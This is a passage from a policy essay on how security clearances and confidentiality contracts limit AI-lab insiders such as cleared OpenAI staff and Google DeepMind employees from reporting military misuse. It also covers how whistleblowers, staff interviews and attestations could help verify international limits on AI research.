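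Cleared OpenAI employees need permission from both the company and the government to speak, because OpenAI cannot declassify information and declassification does not release them from the company's confidentiality agreement. Suppose a cleared safety researcher saw the military using a model for mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI has said it will not allow. The researcher could tell a cleared manager, and OpenAI could end its contract with the military. The researcher could also go to an inspector general, but could not share the classified details with an uncleared colleague or a newspaper.

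OpenAI presents these cleared staff as one of the safeguards that will keep the military within agreed limits. They may well be a good safeguard, but the public cannot check, because the people who could notice a violation are forbidden to describe it. The Intercept found that the government had redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract. For other redacted passages, it cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

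Google staff objected to classified work before they knew much about it. In April 2026, hundreds of AI researchers urged the company to refuse such work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed a deal anyway. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that many colleagues still did not know about the deal because the company had never clearly told them. Staff also worried that the military would use their work in ways they could not see.

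Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had sent the company's head a 25-page proposal for limits in its Pentagon contract. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he learned the deal had been signed from a group chat at 11:45 at night. He left in June and published an essay accusing the company of breaking its promises. He could criticise the deal because he was arguing about its terms and Google's public pledges. An employee with a security clearance who knew how the military was using the model would have had better evidence but much less freedom to publish it.

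### Insiders and international agreements

Researchers who study how countries could verify limits on AI count on insiders to talk. Rival governments would not take each other's word that they had stopped a dangerous project, and some violations would be hard to see from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate ways of checking large-scale AI development. Three depend on chips or devices attached to them and still need substantial technical work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence gathering, which governments already use in other fields.

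Whistleblower programmes and interviews work because large groups find it hard to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Builders, electricians and chip suppliers may also notice an undeclared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey of verification methods, rates both as highly feasible within a year.

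Insiders are especially important for detecting secret research because it can need little equipment. About half of the algorithmic advances used in two leading AI models took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, according to work cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher knew of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. He put whistleblowers first among eight ways to uncover covert projects, ahead of spying and search warrants. He also suggested that at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that it is doing no banned research. An insider who knew otherwise would then have to lie or refuse to sign instead of just keeping quiet.

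Governments would have to make it safe to talk. Scher suggested rewards like those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that such rewards could look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Baker and colleagues proposed that employees regularly visit a building secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. The employer and the inspectors would agree beforehand on what staff could disclose, to protect the company's code and models.

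A determined government could still confine a project to a few loyal, closely watched people. AI could make that easier by replacing the engineers who might have talked. In the Californian example, far fewer people would witness the company's work if its agents did most of the research. Baker and colleagues suggested that countries could require AI systems that do engineering work to be trained to report violations. Someone could remove that training, but that person would know about the violation and might report it.

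Company contracts and classification would both obstruct a treaty that relied on insiders to report to inspectors. A country could deal with the contracts by passing a law that voids any clause stopping staff from talking to inspectors. Classification is a harder problem, because an American who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project might face a charge of passing defence information to a foreign government, the most heavily punished offence in the Espionage Act. Each government would need to authorise insiders' reports in advance, including reports about its own classified projects.
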